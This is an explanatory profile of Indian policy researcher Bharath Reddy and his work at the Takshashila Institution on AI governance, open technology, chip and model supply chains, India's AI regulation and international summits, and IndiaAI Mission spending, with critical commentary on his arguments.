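# Bharath Reddy on AI Governance and High-Tech Geopolitics from India

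## Who is Bharath Reddy, and how does he approach AI policy?

Bharath Reddy is an Indian policy researcher and an associate fellow at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru. He writes about AI governance and high-tech geopolitics, the rivalry between states over chips, telecom networks, AI and other technologies that bring power. India depends on other countries for much of what AI needs, including the strongest models and the most advanced chips. Reddy studies what a country in that position should build, what it should buy and from whom, and which rules it should set.

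A few terms recur throughout his work. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first designed for drawing images, which perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers it learns in training, anyone may download and run, though its training data and code may stay secret. Export controls are government restrictions on selling or transferring chips, models or related technology abroad. Strategic autonomy is India's foreign-policy aim of staying free to make its own decisions by not depending on any one power.

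### Career and institution

Reddy came to policy from engineering. He spent 12 years building software for 4G LTE base stations, the radio equipment that connects mobile phones to a network, according to his official biography, Takshashila Institution's *Bharath Reddy*. He did that work at two leading Indian telecom firms, according to India's World's *Bharath Reddy*. According to an older version of Takshashila Institution's *Bharath Reddy*, he has a bachelor's degree in engineering and is an alumnus of the Graduate Certificate in Public Policy, a 12-week Takshashila course. He now manages and co-teaches its technology specialisation and a six-week course on the politics and policy of AI.

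The Takshashila Institution describes itself as an independent, non-partisan and non-profit centre for research and education in public policy, and says it wants to influence policy. Reddy works in its High-Tech Geopolitics Programme, which covers AI, semiconductors, critical minerals, open technology and advanced computing. Two of his regular co-authors are Pranay Kotasthane, who chairs the programme and is the institution's deputy director, and Nitin Pai, who co-founded the institution and directs it.

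Takshashila Institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme* states its standpoint as "an Indian national interest perspective". In practice, this means treating technology as a means to an end and leaving open where it comes from. *An Open Tech Strategy for India* (Gupta, Gargeyas and colleagues, 2023), which Reddy co-wrote with eight others, argues that unhindered access to advanced technology is in the national interest because such technology can bring Indians peace and prosperity. Reddy applied the same test to AI in a March 2026 blog post, Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026), arguing that India does not have to make everything itself. Depending on the task, he wrote, India might do best with an American lab's most capable model, an open-source model, or an Indian model that performs better in a particular setting.

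His example is an app that identifies crop pests from a photograph. A specialised model trained on local soils, weather and crop diseases diagnoses the problem, while a small language model only translates, so that farmers can talk to the system in their own language. Local data is scarce, since in many cases nobody has collected it yet, and a bigger model would not supply it.

The national-interest test can also lead Reddy to conclusions that an analyst in Washington would be unlikely to reach. In 2026, during the war in West Asia, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In the brief *Impact Of The West Asian War On AI Development and Diffusion*, Reddy and his colleague Shobhankita Reddy (2026) saw an opening for India to offer itself as a safer place for data centres. They also noted that Chinese open-weight models were gaining ground in Africa, and thought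 that competing ecosystems might serve most countries better than dominance by a few companies from a single country. The test is less helpful when interests within India conflict. For instance, India's data-centre policy offers a 20-year tax holiday, and the national interest does not settle how to divide the gains and costs between data-centre owners, taxpayers and other users of the power grid.

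### Taking the supply chain apart

Reddy usually analyses AI stage by stage. Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence* sets out the method he shares with his colleagues, which is to split AI into data, compute, models and applications and look for India's opportunities and vulnerabilities at each stage. The split matters because control varies by stage. A few companies may dominate chipmaking while thousands compete to build applications, and a policy that suits one stage may waste money at another. In *Building the Yard*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania, Reddy (2024) warned that AI might not deliver its benefits in health, education and government if a few dominant companies, or their home countries, kept control of its building blocks.

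The brief on the West Asian war extends this method from compute to the materials used to make chips. Chipmakers use helium as a coolant. The United States, Russia and Qatar dominate its supply, and it is difficult and expensive to stockpile because it leaks. In March 2026, after strikes on the industrial city of Ras Laffan, the state company QatarEnergy declared force majeure, a legal notice that events beyond its control prevented it from meeting its contracts. About 30% of the world's helium capacity went offline. Israel and Jordan produce two-thirds of the world's bromine, which chipmakers use in etching.

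Energy was the larger worry. The South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix have nearly 80% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. South Korea relies heavily on fossil fuels shipped through the Strait of Hormuz, which the war had effectively closed. Taiwan, which makes 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, is in a similar position. A government that thinks of compute as something it buys from an American chip company would overlook these dependencies.

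Reddy and Reddy did not expect a helium crisis, since chipmakers can outbid other buyers. They reported that energy costs had squeezed manufacturers' profits but had not yet reduced the supply of chips. The harm they describe comes mainly from higher prices. More expensive energy, insurance and shipping hurt small firms more than large ones, and AI becomes more expensive for countries like India. That is a serious problem, but it is a different risk from losing access altogether, and the brief does not estimate how likely either one is.

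### Who could cut India off

At every stage, Reddy looks for the danger of losing access. Gupta and colleagues had already argued that because two or three companies dominate each segment of the semiconductor supply chain, a government can use controls to deny other countries access, or use hardware espionage to "contaminate" the whole chain.

Reddy and Reddy extend the worry to AI models. Indians get the most advanced AI either as proprietary models, mostly from American labs such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, or as open-weight models from Chinese and American developers. They use a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic to show how vulnerable access to proprietary models is. When Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons, the US government designated it a "supply chain risk", while OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted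 the Pentagon's terms. They conclude that frontier AI can be a tool of American foreign policy. The dispute is good evidence that the US government will put heavy pressure on its own AI companies, but weaker evidence that Indian customers might lose service, because it was about how the American military could use the models.

A closer precedent comes from the oil industry. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, reports that Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian company with Russian ties, in response to European Union sanctions against Russia, and later restored them. The company lost access even though India was not the target and the sanctions were not American. Lawfare also notes that orders to suspend core digital services have been rare and narrow, so the case shows that a cut-off can happen but is little guide to how often to expect one.

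Some of India's weak points can cause disruption even when nobody has made a hostile decision about the country. More than 60% of its internet traffic passes through West Asia and lands at Mumbai. Cable cuts in the Red Sea in September 2025 caused shutdowns and delays across large parts of India, and the country depends on foreign fleets for cable repairs. Reddy and Reddy recommend adding landing points and overland routes, and building India's own capacity to repair cables.

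### Why he prefers open technology

Where a few suppliers control a stage of the supply chain, Reddy usually favors open technology, meaning software, hardware designs and standards that anyone may use, study and change. He held this view before he wrote much about AI, and at first he argued for it mainly on economic grounds.

*Nurturing open source is in our national interest*, which Reddy wrote for Deccan Herald as a programme manager at Takshashila, starts with the log4j vulnerability, a flaw in a free software component used across the internet. Reddy wrote that more than 85% of India's internet runs on free and open-source software, yet volunteers maintain much of it and donations pay for it. He called this a market failure. Everyone gains from the code, so nobody has enough reason to pay for its upkeep, even though maintenance costs a tiny amount compared with the damage when something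 breaks. He added that open code saves money and prevents lock-in, where a customer cannot leave a supplier without great expense. "Digital sovereignty" appears near the end of the article as one motive among several.

Strategic autonomy became the main concern in *An Open Tech Strategy for India*, first published in December 2022. Gupta and colleagues noted that in 2020 China and Hong Kong supplied, by value, 64% of India's telephone imports, 68% of its computer imports and 64% of its integrated circuit imports, and they proposed open hardware as a way to reduce that dependence. They recommended that governments buy open-source software wherever an adequate product exists, and that the state give recurring grants to the open-source projects its own systems rely on, whether Indian or foreign. They also wanted a government chip laboratory in Chandigarh to publish its process design kit, the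 set of files engineers need to design chips for a particular factory. Finally, they wanted India to work with friendly countries on projects such as RISC-V, an open version of the basic instruction set that a processor executes.

One passage concerns the equipment that Reddy used to work on. In 4G and 5G networks, proprietary interfaces between components encourage operators to buy a complete system from a single vendor. Open RAN (open radio access network) standardises those interfaces so that operators can combine parts from several companies. In much of his later thinking on AI, Reddy is likewise less interested in who makes a component than in whether the buyer can replace it.

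The strategy includes critics' comments on the previous draft at the back, and some of the objections are strong. Mihir Mahajan warned that a rule to buy only open source could tie the government to a dead-end project, and proposed treating openness as one factor alongside quality, cost and paid support. Rahul Matthan pointed out that open source avoids lock-in but can be fragile, because a small group of developers may maintain critical code. Akshay S Dinesh criticized the plan for a national open-source office, writing that Kerala already had such a body and that copying it without first studying its failings would produce "a national level waste". The next version kept both the purchasing rule and the office, and included no study of the Kerala body. Matthan's objection is the least damaging, since the proposed grants are meant to address that fragility. The other two concern whether the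 Indian state can choose and run such projects well, which the strategy barely addresses.

The case for openness is also different for AI models than for software. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the ability to inspect, modify and replicate is central to open source, and that developers market models as "open-source" while keeping their data, code and methods closed. Reddy made the same distinction in April 2025, when the news site MediaNama asked him about the government's investment in Sarvam AI, an Indian model developer. He replied that fully open-source models allow complete inspection and recreation, but that even open-weight models such as Llama or DeepSeek "can significantly broaden usage and reduce barriers" (Takshashila Institution, *Bharath Reddy quoted in MediaNama*, 2025). His argument for open-weight models therefore has to rest on access, cost and competition, because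 these models lack much of the transparency that the 2023 strategy praised. Access is a solid enough ground, since a developer cannot take back a model that an Indian company has already downloaded, though it can stop releasing new ones.

Reddy has continued to favour open technology. In *Strengthening the IndiaAI mission*, he and Panicker urged the government to promote open-source work through its national AI programme. The 2026 war brief again recommends RISC-V, this time along with open alternatives to CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software platform for running code on its GPUs.

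### The body of work, and who wrote it

Reddy's longer papers are nearly all joint. *A Pathway to AI Governance*, which Takshashila Institution dates to November 2023, has five authors. In 2026 he co-wrote an annual review of AI governance (February), the war brief (April), *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* with Kotasthane and Pai (August), a paper with Rijesh Panicker on speeding up AI use in India (September), and one with Kotasthane on narratives and chokepoints in AI geopolitics (October). His policy advisories, which comment on official proposals, carry only his name. He wrote two in 2026, one on generative AI and copyright (February) and one on draft rules for AI in courts (June).

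Reddy has written shorter pieces both alone and with co-authors. In February 2026, he and Sridhar Krishna analysed India's national budget for Technopolitik, the programme's newsletter. That autumn, he alone wrote two articles for The Indian Express, one on why the United States and China are unlikely to limit AI development and one on a Chinese export order. He and Kotasthane wrote an article for The Hindu in September on China's lead in open AI. He has also written for Deccan Herald, the Economic & Political Weekly and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's Strategist.

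Blog posts have a different standing from the papers. The Takshashila Institution describes them on its *Blogs* page as "individual standpoints" that do not amount to its policy recommendations. A post can still have several authors. An older version of the page credits a May 2025 post on the repeal of an American chip-export rule to Reddy, Panicker, Kotasthane and Ashwin Prasad.

Credit is not always clear, even for a major paper. The web page for the open technology strategy names only Pai and Kotasthane (2022) as authors, while the document itself lists nine people alphabetically by first name, so the order doesn't show who wrote what. Reddy can safely be credited with arguments he repeats under his own name, such as the case for open source, but arguments that appear only in a joint paper belong to the group.

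Some of Reddy's pieces include a disclosure of AI use. The Takshashila Institution's *Statement on the Use of AI* (2026) requires staff to disclose any use of AI in their work, reach their own conclusions and verify whatever the tools produce. It does not allow AI to be named as an author, so the people who sign a paper are responsible for all of it.

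## How does he think AI should be regulated, in India and internationally?

Reddy wants light rules for most uses of AI in India and strict ones where a mistake could deprive people of their rights. He also wants the government to keep AI markets competitive, which he and his co-authors treat as part of regulation. He is less hopeful about international rules. In May 2025 he and three colleagues called for a multilateral consensus on AI, but by July 2026 he was explaining why rivalry between states weakens such agreements.

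### A remedy for each stage of the supply chain

In *A Pathway to AI Governance*, Reddy, Pai and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of how they think India should regulate AI. They thought the global debate about ethics and safety had overshadowed the more immediate question of how to govern a fast-changing industry that a few companies might come to control. They answered it separately for data, compute, models and applications.

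At the data stage, they worry that large technology companies collect personal data in return for free services and then keep it from competitors. They propose a market in which individuals own their data and decide who may use it. India already has a small version of this in its Account Aggregator framework, which lets people consent to have their financial records passed between banks, insurers and mutual funds. They would extend it to other records, such as fitness tracker data that a user wants to share with a doctor. They would also open up taxpayer-funded datasets, including the archives of the state broadcasters Doordarshan and All India Radio. But they concede that the consent system is suited to applications that consult a person's data, not to training models. It would therefore do little about the advantage that big companies get from training on data nobody else has.

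Indian AI companies rent most of their compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing AI products. Egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a provider's cloud, discourage customers from leaving. The authors suggest an industry-led body to write and enforce codes of conduct, an idea they take from India's telecom regulator. They do not explain how it would restrain the dominant companies, which would presumably be among its members.

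They worry that companies with an early lead in AI models will shape regulation to protect it, and point out that executives at Microsoft and OpenAI had called for licences to operate the most powerful AI tools. They would prefer a market with models ranging from proprietary to fully open, and they repeat the open technology strategy's call for grants to open-source projects. They also dismissed warnings that AI might threaten human survival as "speculative". When the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, they sided with critics who said it exaggerated hypothetical risks and ignored real ones, such as reliance on inaccurate tools.

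Most people encounter AI at the application stage, where it can discriminate in hiring and lending, help a government spy on its citizens or spread disinformation. The authors say the least about this stage. They recommend rules that vary with the risk of each use, along the lines of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Otherwise they expect competition at the earlier stages to let the market meet users' needs. Competition may make a hiring tool cheaper and more accurate, but it does not give a rejected applicant any way to challenge the result.

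### When to tighten the rules

In *A Framework for Governing Emerging Technologies*, Reddy and Naik (2025) argue that rules should tighten as a technology matures. Shambhavi Naik, Takshashila's head of research, works on biotechnology, and the paper draws on the institution's earlier work on gene editing. It starts from the "pacing problem", the gap between the arrival of a new technology and the rules that make it safe. Early on, nobody knows much about a technology's risks, and strict regulation could stifle useful research. Once many people use it, the risks are clearer and the potential harm is greater. Reddy and Naik also see a place for "soft law", meaning informal and adaptable measures such as public consultations and sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

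The framework has eight steps, adapted from the policy scholar Eugene Bardach. Analysts first study the technology, then identify the people it affects and the moral dilemmas it raises. They narrow down the government's objectives, choose possible policies and criteria for judging them, and project the outcomes. Finally, they confront the trade-offs, decide, and explain the decision to the public. Reddy and Naik suggest checking that at least three mutually exclusive policies could achieve each objective, so that analysts don't build a favourite solution into it. They also recommend separating policymaking from regulation and service delivery, as India did when it reformed telecoms.

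None of this determines how much safety a country should give up for growth or strategic autonomy. Reddy and Naik admit that balancing competing interests is "more of an art than a science". Their advice on timing is also risky for AI, which can reach millions of users before a regulator has good evidence about it.

The AI Governance Guidelines that India issued in November 2025 match the light-touch regulation and soft law that Reddy and his co-authors had recommended. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of voluntary commitments in which existing laws deal with harm and sector regulators, such as those for finance and healthcare, handle high-risk uses. The guidelines establish an AI Governance Group and propose an AI Safety Institute to test systems and develop standards. But a voluntary code is poorly suited to the 2024 paper's main concerns,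 since a dominant cloud company has no reason to give up its egress fees unless it has to. The guidelines also come without dedicated funding for enforcement, as Goswami and colleagues note, so India may struggle to tighten its rules when it needs to.

### Copyright, deepfakes and the courts

In February 2026 the Takshashila Institution published Reddy's advisory on an official working paper about generative AI and copyright. He and his co-authors had treated the subject mainly as a question of competition in 2024, when authors, programmers and the photography company Getty Images were suing AI developers for using their work. They expected that victories for the plaintiffs would make training data scarcer or more expensive, which would favour big companies with large databases of their own. They also expected powerful intermediaries to emerge and bundle licences without paying creators properly.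 These are good reasons to design a licensing system carefully, but they do not determine what AI companies owe the people whose work they use.

The joint papers discuss deepfakes only briefly. The 2024 paper warns that they can sway public opinion and discredit political opponents, and the 2026 report notes that India now requires labels on synthetic media.

Reddy's comments on AI in courts are much more detailed. In June 2026 judges sought public views on the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft based on principles that include human primacy, transparency and judicial independence. Reddy (2026), in *Comments on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts*, welcomed the draft's presumption in favour of responsible adoption, because AI could help courts with their backlog of cases. He also supported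 its bans on algorithmic adjudication, risk scoring and predictive profiling. He then proposed five amendments, which Takshashila Institution's *Policy Advisory* sets out in full:

- **Audits.** The draft lets only the courts audit their own systems. Reddy would allow independent auditors with security clearance, bound by confidentiality agreements.
- **Human oversight.** The draft requires a human to be involved, but people tend to trust automated systems too much. Reddy would have each system display its own uncertainty and make reviewers engage with its output. Courts would also log how often officers override it, and investigate any officer who never does.
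- **Generative AI.** The draft permits AI translation, transcription and legal research, yet it imposes heavy checks on generative AI, which does much of that work. Reddy would keep full checks for anything that affects rights, evidence or legal reasoning and relax them for routine administrative tasks.
- **Bias.** Since judicial records reflect past discrimination, he considers some bias inevitable. He would test each system separately by caste, religion, sex, disability, language and other categories, and have a named official certify that the remaining bias is acceptable.
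- **Private vendors.** The draft denies vendors exclusive rights to tools they develop with court data. Reddy would keep tools built mainly on that data in public ownership, but let companies retain their general-purpose models and license them to the courts.

The amendment on oversight is the most useful because it replaces a formality with something an auditor can measure. The generative AI amendment needs more care. Reddy gives translating a routine notice as an example of a low-stakes task, but a wrong date could make someone miss a hearing.

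When the state uses AI on people who cannot choose another provider, Reddy wants binding duties, outside inspection and written evidence rather than reliance on voluntary good behaviour. A risk-based approach should lead to such requirements in these cases.

### Why speed keeps winning

Goswami and colleagues concluded that in 2025 "every major power chose innovation over accountability". The Trump administration had revoked a Biden-era order that required developers to disclose large training runs. The European Union was considering simpler requirements for its AI Act after pressure from industry and some member states. China was pushing AI into every part of its economy, and India relied on self-regulation. Goswami and colleagues scored all four from 0 to 10 on five criteria, and they acknowledge that the scores are partly subjective.

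Their own evidence suggests a milder conclusion, that governments were leaning towards innovation but from very different starting points. The EU still had the most comprehensive rules of the four, China required companies to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the state, and at least 27 American states passed more than 70 AI-related laws in 2025.

In *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, Reddy (2026) tried to explain why this trend is so hard to reverse. He used a causal loop diagram, which shows how the factors in a system raise or lower one another, and disclosed that he had brainstormed it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The diagram centres on "creative insecurity", the political scientist Mark Taylor's term for how foreign military or economic threats push rival groups within a country to unite and spend heavily on science and technology.

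Reddy describes two self-reinforcing loops driven by insecurity. In the Build Race, an insecure government adopts industrial policy, which attracts investment and raises the country's AI capability. Rivals then feel less secure and do the same. In the Sinking Floor, insecure states refuse binding commitments, so international agreements are weak and lose credibility. States don't trust these agreements to restrain their rivals, so they stay insecure.

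A third loop, the Lagging Brake, works in the opposite direction. AI causes visible harm, the public demands oversight, and governments pass effective regulation. But harm takes time to appear, and lobbying grows along with investment. Commoditisation also weakens the brake because, as capable models become cheap and widely available, thousands of organisations deploy them and regulators have no obvious place to intervene.

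Reddy wants capable models to be widely available and favours openness for the sake of competition and autonomy, but the diagram implies that openness also makes AI harder to regulate. His post does not address this conflict, although he and colleagues had already acknowledged that controls against misuse are harder to enforce on fully open models.

The idea of a lagging brake fits some of the American evidence well. The only major federal AI law of 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, deals with intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. The victims are identifiable and the harm is easy to understand. The idea fits state laws on frontier models less well, since these address dangers that have mostly not materialised. California's SB 53 has required developers to report safety incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline,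 according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of that threshold. Regulation can therefore arrive before a disaster, but the penalties in these laws are small.

In his post, Reddy blames lobbying and commoditisation for weak regulation. He does not mention that a national government that wants to win the AI race can also weaken regulation directly. In December 2025, for example, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal funding to states not enforcing them.

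### The summits and the two levers

Reddy sees the Sinking Floor in the series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and Delhi. He says the declarations grew broader and the commitments thinner each time, with "the two most capable states walking away in Paris" in February 2025.

The focus of the summits did change. Goswami and colleagues record that Bletchley was about existential risk and global cooperation, while Paris emphasised the public interest and sustainability. Lawfare found that Paris also focused heavily on economic opportunity. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) explains that India named its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around those three themes. But the move away from safety was less steady than Reddy suggests, because Seoul produced safety commitments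 from companies that were more concrete than Bletchley's declaration.

He is also wrong about Paris if he means the United States and China, because only one of these two leading AI powers refused to sign the declaration. The joint report he helped write lists China and India among the 58 countries that signed, and the United States and Britain as the ones that refused. (Elsewhere it mistakenly replaces Britain with the EU.) China's signature still doesn't vindicate the summits, since the declaration was not binding and China gave up little by signing it.

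Reddy thinks two things could change the outcome. The first is a focusing event, a shock that makes governments act without waiting for harm to accumulate. His example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own and prompted governments to consider overseeing models before their release. This example departs from the 2024 paper, which was very doubtful about warnings from AI companies. The second is better monitoring, which would let governments respond sooner.

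Monitoring is the more practical of the two, because no government can choose when a shock happens. A shock could also make matters worse. A model that can break into computer systems alarms regulators, but rival states will also want it as a weapon, and by Reddy's logic that would speed up the Build Race. The diagram gives the direction of each influence but not its size, so it cannot show which effect would be stronger.

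### Could the United States and China agree on limits?

On 25 September 2026, The Indian Express published an article by Reddy headlined "US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems". One reason to expect this, from his July diagram, is that each country would have to hold back while doubting that the other was doing the same.

That month the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title adds that readers shouldn't count them out either, reported that fear of catastrophe had also put AI at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between the two leaders. Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to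 Slow AI Development?* (2026) raised a concern similar to Reddy's lagging brake, that AI capabilities are advancing too fast for most institutions, including governments, to keep up.

A narrower agreement may be easier to reach. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) accepts Reddy's forecast about speed but argues that the two countries can still make the race safer. It argues that the United States can have a national-security interest in AI safety without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. An agreement to report serious accidents, for instance, would not require either country to give up any capability. Reddy's diagram explains why states refuse binding limits on their power, but it is a much weaker argument against agreements that impose no such limits.

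### What remains of the call for consensus

In 2024 Reddy and colleagues treated whether countries should harmonise their AI rules as an open question. A year later, he and three co-authors argued in Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* that attempts to control AI through hardware would probably fail, because ideas and code spread whatever governments do. They added that such attempts would make global agreement harder, and that the world instead needs "a multilateral consensus based on open standards and voluntary disclosure".

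His later diagnosis only partly undermines the proposal. Insecure states refuse binding commitments, but they might agree to voluntary disclosure because it requires none. It would not do much to calm them, though, because a government that fears a rival's secret project will not be reassured by what the rival chooses to reveal. To break the loop, states would need some way to check one another's disclosures, and Reddy's second lever, better monitoring, could help with that.

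He has not explained how such checks would work. One option is to build location tracking and limits on use into advanced chips, but he and his co-authors oppose this in the May 2025 post, arguing that it would add costs, invite surveillance and undermine the autonomy of the countries that buy the chips. These objections are reasonable from a buyer's point of view. Inspections, outside testing of models and reports from whistleblowers remain possible alternatives, but neither post discusses them.

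Reddy also says little in these pieces about India's part in safety talks. The July post does not assign its levers to any particular country, and the May 2025 post's advice for India concerns chips, talent and investment. Goswami and colleagues mention that India uses the G20 to argue for "balanced norms", but do not specify what those norms should be. One role that would follow from Reddy's argument is independent monitoring. If India's AI Safety Institute could test foreign models, the country would depend less on what American and Chinese developers chose to disclose.

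## What computing power, chips and models does he think India should pay for?

Reddy wants the Indian government to pay for datasets, open-source tools and applications that private companies have little reason to build, not for a frontier model of India's own. He also doubts that the government needs to buy GPUs. His main subject here is the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, which funds computing power, models and datasets from a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years.

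### The case against building everything at home

AI sovereignty means a country's control over the AI it depends on, but people disagree about how much control is enough. In his March 2026 post for the Takshashila Institution, Reddy complained that the term had come to mean "a range of nebulous things". The most ambitious version is building the whole AI stack at home, from chips to applications, which he thinks India probably can't do.

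He compares the mission's budget of $1.2 billion over five years, or about $0.24 billion a year, with the capital spending of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet spent $91 billion in 2025, roughly 380 times as much. It expected almost to double that in 2026, while India budgeted about $0.12 billion for the mission in 2026-27, so the ratio would be closer to 1,500 times. Reddy and Reddy put the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at between $660 billion and $770 billion.

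The comparison leaves out private money in India. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, reports that the country's sovereign AI sector has raised more than $5.5 billion since 2024, spread across 1,700 firms. That total is only about 6% of what Alphabet spent in one year, so Reddy's conclusion about frontier models holds. But the comparison with Alphabet doesn't show whether smaller models are worth the money, such as the two 2026 models that the Indian developer Sarvam trained on roughly 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to ThePrint's *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (2026).

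Reddy also argues that vertical integration makes it very hard for a newcomer to challenge a company that already owns data, compute, models and the apps that reach customers. He therefore expects a few companies to dominate. He would be content with competition between firms from several countries, "even if none of them is Indian".

Reddy was more hopeful in his February 2024 essay, *Building the Yard*, where he wanted rules that would help local companies compete with global giants. But he was already doubtful about Indian models. India had 16% of the world's AI workforce, yet more than 80% of its best AI researchers moved abroad. He thought Indian companies would do better at building applications, which depend more on ordinary engineering skill.

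### What he would fund instead

Reddy expects open-source models to lag behind frontier models but thinks they are good enough for most uses. Users can run them wherever they like and keep control of their data. He argues that many strong models from universities and research organisations have few users because developers cannot easily find or deploy them. He therefore thinks the IndiaAI Mission should work on discovery and distribution as well as paying for models.

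He also proposes "public money, public code" as a rule for funding models and buying government systems, so that any Indian developer or business can build on the results. Sarvam has partly followed the rule by making the models it trained on government compute available for anyone to use, though the rule's name implies publishing the code too. The rule has a drawback that Reddy does not discuss. A company that must give away what it builds has less to sell, so the state may have to pay a larger share of the cost.

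He supports the mission's focus on applications for farming, health and education. Huge numbers of people need help in these areas but can pay little, so companies that want to maximise revenue are unlikely to build for them. His crop-pest app is an example of what the money would buy. A specialised model makes the diagnosis, and a small language model only translates. Reddy considers large language models impractical for such a service at scale, whereas small ones can run on a phone and speak with the farmer. Researchers, crop specialists and farmers would have to create the missing training data together. The government could then buy such apps to encourage companies to build them.

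Other researchers agree with Reddy about data. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2025 that global technology firms hold most of Indians' digital data inside their own platforms, and that India urgently needs public data for its models. The Dialogue, an Indian think tank, surveyed 308 people involved in AI and found that their main constraints were a shortage of skilled workers and a lack of standardised data, according to Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026). The survey also found that open-source models were heavily used and that market concentration mattered less than talent and data. This last finding weakens the argument Reddy made in 2024, when dominant companies were his chief concern.

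*Building the Yard* also suggested using AI within the government. Reddy drew on Vijay Kelkar and Ajay Shah, who argue that a state struggles most with tasks that combine many transactions, official discretion, high stakes and secrecy, such as collecting taxes. AI could process the transactions and leave less to officials' discretion. Reddy also warned there that widespread adoption might destroy low-skilled jobs, on which much of India's workforce depends. He does not return to this risk in the March 2026 post, although the risk is directly relevant to how fast the government should promote AI.

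### Getting AI into use

Reddy's alternative depends on AI diffusion, the spread of AI use through an economy. He and Rijesh Panicker wrote about it in *Why and How India Should Accelerate AI Diffusion*, which the Takshashila Institution published on 30 September 2026. In a July 2026 paper for the institution, their colleague Arindam Goswami argued that the payoff from AI investment depends on how fast organisations adopt the technology. Goswami, who thanks Reddy for comments, wants the IndiaAI Mission to shift its compute from training models to running them for users (inference).

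Estimates of AI adoption in India differ widely. ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, puts adoption among small and medium-sized firms at 15%, and blames high costs, a lack of skills and a shortage of easy-to-use tools. *India is racing ahead in AI adoption* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that the consultancy Deloitte found nearly 40% of Indian companies using AI at scale, against 28% worldwide. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Deloitte's sample contains larger companies. If so, public money would do more good among small firms, since the large ones are adopting AI without it.

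One farming project suggests what such money could achieve. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, said that an AI tool for farmers took nine months to set up in the Indian state of Maharashtra, three months in Ethiopia and three weeks at the Indian dairy cooperative Amul, according to Digital Watch's *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI* (2026). The later teams were faster because they could reuse what earlier ones had learned, and sharing that know-how costs far less than a new model or thousands of GPUs. EkStep Foundation's *100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030* (2026) proposes to repeat this for 100 uses of AI. A single tool is weak evidence, though, and the figures come from the plan's promoters.

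### Where the IndiaAI money goes

Reddy and Krishna (2026), in *#146 Budget Analysis*, found that the government had cut its estimate of the mission's spending in 2025-26 from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore (a crore is ten million). It budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026-27, less than half the ₹2,060 crore a year that the full allocation of ₹10,300 crore would average. In Outlook Business' *Where is Deep Tech in India’s Budget?*, the chief executive Nakul Kundra called the new figure right-sizing rather than retreat. That is plausible, because a programme that expects to spend only 40% of its budget probably has trouble finding good projects quickly enough.

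The mission has spent much of its money so far on compute. It has paid out more than ₹1,100 crore in compute subsidies, over 85% of it to developers of Indian generative models, such as Sarvam and BharatGen. The other parts of the mission seem to have received little funding.

Reddy and Krishna suggest two reasons for the subsidies: to create demand for Indian data centres and to support work in farming, health and education. They expected tax breaks in the same budget to do much more for data centres than the subsidies would. If they are right, the first reason no longer justifies the subsidies. The second reason is also weak if the bottleneck is data, as Reddy says in a later post. Neither author calls the spending a mistake.

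*Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India*, an earlier Takshashila Institution post that grew out of discussions across its research team, was blunter. It said the mission was spread too thin over seven areas and risked a "spray-and-pray" approach to investment. It called for the mission to concentrate on a few areas, such as a unified data platform that private companies could use.

The budget analysis is more favourable to general research funding. The Research, Development and Innovation Fund is to provide ₹100,000 crore over six years, mainly through cheap loans, and the National Research Foundation aims to raise ₹50,000 crore over five years for grants. AI will get only part of this money, but Reddy and Krishna argue that the schemes address a more basic problem, weak research in Indian universities and companies. Better laboratories might also keep some researchers from emigrating.

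### American rules and Indian GPUs

The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export-control rule of January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 trusted allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy without restriction. India was in the second tier, where the rule capped the number of chips a country could buy. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect.

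In their May 2025 post for the Takshashila Institution, Reddy and three co-authors argued that the cap would have done India little direct harm, because it was far above current demand. They worried more about the indirect effects. Many multinationals have engineering offices in India, known as global capability centres. As the country approached its cap, the US government might have required these offices to get special permission to buy chips, or refused them. Companies would then have had a reason to move their most advanced work to first-tier countries, and Indian talent and investment would have followed.

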